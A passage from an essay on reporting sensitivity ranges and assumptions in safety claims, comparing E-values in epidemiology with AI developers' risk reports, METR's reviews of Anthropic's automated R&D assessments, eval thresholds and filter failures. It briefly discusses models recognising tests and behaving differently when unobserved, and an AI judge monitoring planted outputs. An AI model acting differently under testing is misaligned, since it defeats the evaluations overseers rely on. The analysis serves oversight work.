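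These verdicts bore little relation to the E-values. The median was 1.82 where authors dismissed confounding and 1.88 where they took it seriously. An E-value of 1.8 can be reassuring in one field and worrying in another, so the similar medians alone don't prove that any verdict was wrong. But only 19 of the 87 papers compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field, and without that comparison the authors had little basis for a verdict.

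Papers without E-values were no better at addressing unmeasured confounding. Blum and colleagues matched 69 of the E-value papers with papers from the same journal issues that didn't use E-values, and 52 of these comparison papers didn't discuss unmeasured confounding.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that the survey documents misuse. They point out that 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value for the estimate but not for its confidence interval. At least a quarter of the studies that dismissed confounding had an E-value of 1 for the interval, meaning that the interval included "no effect" before anyone allowed for confounding. They also suspect that researchers report E-values mainly when the values are large, and they want journals to require some sensitivity analysis of every observational study that makes a causal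 claim. A similar rule for AI developers would require the table for every release, including those where the results look bad.

Readers should also check how a paper handles sensitivity results that conflict with its main analysis. *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* surveyed trials that compare treated patients with patients from outside the trial. Only 32 of them (17.8%) ran a sensitivity analysis of the main outcome. Eight of those found a result inconsistent with the main analysis, and only two discussed why.

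### METR's reviews of Anthropic's automated R&D sections

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate.

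The most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have ticked the same box. So even 16 answers of "unlikely" could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR suggests adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

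The survey's wording also nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic told employees at the start that it would use the survey to rule a higher danger level in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 still gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. If some people had misread the question and answered too high, and others too low, this procedure would correct only the answers that were too high. METR found no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it saw only summaries of them.

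One of the five never directly said that the threshold had not been met, but Anthropic presented the missing answer as a negative one. METR counted this as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

Two of METR's objections concern assumptions that no survey of this kind could test. Anthropic assumed, without giving an argument, that AI research would serve as an early warning for other fields. It also treated full automation as the point where danger begins, although a model that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could still speed up progress greatly.

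METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but the public use came after the release, so it could not have justified the decision to release it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found a different problem with the August section. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises that threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause of the speedup.

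A report should state how far an estimate is from the tipping point, as well as which side it falls on. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions put the estimate below two, but only readers of the private one could see that the margin was about 1.5%.

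METR's own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was also about two, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concludes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold of two. Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" it. The argument could go on indefinitely unless the policy specifies what happens when such a wide range includes the threshold.

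Outsiders can't resolve it either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but not the evidence behind METR's view that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of access and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

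A company can reveal more without giving away its methods. It could withhold a measurement but publish the value at which its conclusion would change, and let the reviewer confirm whether the measurement is above or below that value and by roughly what factor.

### Do companies say what would change their minds?

Stein-Perlman (2025) complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers published test results and a verdict but rarely connected the two. OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that it was below the danger threshold without explaining what score would have put it above. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge without human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't say what those thresholds meant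 or which tests its conclusion depended on.

Stein-Perlman also doubted the scores. On part of one research benchmark, Anthropic's model Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, but 0.51 when METR did. DeepMind's only score for AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when DeepMind allowed several attempts. Without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell whether changes of that size would have altered the verdict.

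Anthropic's later reports address part of the complaint. In October 2025 Anthropic published its pilot report on sabotage risk, along with an internal review and one by METR. The August 2026 Risk Report has numbered claims, a list of limitations and updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also said in advance that a twofold acceleration would change its verdict. But the February survey, which also came after the criticism, could not have produced a result precise enough to support its conclusion. The overall ratings still have no numbers.

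*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also downgraded its own February assessment after discovering an eleven-month gap in the filters. The assessment had assumed that the filters were on. Listing that assumption in a register gives someone a reason to look for such a gap earlier.

### Objections to the practice

Critics say the ranges are arbitrary. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (Ioannidis, Tan and Blum, 2019) argues that no general rule can define a small enough E-value, and that automatic calculation may give researchers an excuse not to think about confounding. VanderWeele and Mathur don't offer cut-offs either, because what counts as small enough depends on the field and on what the researchers have already adjusted for.

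But a developer who leaves out the range is still making a judgement. Reporting only the bound of 0.577% assumes a detection rate of exactly 100% and a design effect of exactly 1, which few people would defend. The objection is strongest where there is little evidence. A range of 5% to 60% for test recognition, for example, reflects two ways of measuring it more than any knowledge of the true value, and the developer shouldn't pick a convenient figure in the middle.

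Another worry is that numbers make guesses look precise. In METR's benchmark estimate, the main analysis found that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fit the data about equally well, give results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR published both ranges, which is the right remedy. The 80% to 94% range for the judge has the same weakness, since it covers chance variation in a sample of 100 but not the possibility that the planted outputs were too easy.

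Replacing the numbers with words such as "low" would hide these problems without solving them. It is better to round the figures and treat a conclusion as undecided if changing the second digit would reverse it.

The third complaint is that no one could ever deploy anything under worst-case bounds. This is true for some assumptions, such as the one about how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. But the joint row of the table uses the worst ends of plausible ranges, not the worst values imaginable, and 280 more clean answers would satisfy it. When no amount of testing could satisfy a bound, the developer still has to choose between stopping, taking the risk and changing the system.

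### What to do when a range crosses the tipping point

The strictest rule is to halt whenever a developer can't justify an assumption, as Barnett and Thiergart propose for high-risk systems. This prevents anyone from avoiding a halt by choosing a favourable range. But applying the rule to every assumption would cause unnecessary halts, because a claim can hold even when the judge is imperfect. The rule works better if it covers only assumptions whose plausible range crosses the tipping point.

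A developer can instead compare expected harms. Suppose that releasing a model that breaks the limit is 20 times as bad as delaying one that meets it. Release is then better only if the chance that the claim is false is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. In the earlier simulation, that chance was about 3% when the detection rate could be as low as 0.5, and about 7% when it could be as low as 0.3. The decision therefore depends on the lowest detection rate considered possible, and whoever sets that value effectively makes the decision. This rule suits frequent, reversible harms, for which developers have records, but for catastrophes the result depends on small probabilities that nobody has measured.

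The remaining option is to add a safeguard that works even if the assumption is false. The limited release does this for the last row of the table, because people read real answers whether or not the model can recognise a test. For a more dangerous system, the developer could withhold the access the model would need to do serious damage, which doesn't require knowing its intentions. Such a safeguard is usually the best response to an assumption that nobody can test. If none exists and the possible harm is severe and irreversible, halting is the safer choice.

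A new safeguard brings its own assumptions, but they are often easier to check. Anthropic's bioweapon filters, for example, were off for 133 million exchanges. An engineer can detect such a failure by sending a daily test request that the filter should block and raising an alarm if it gets through.
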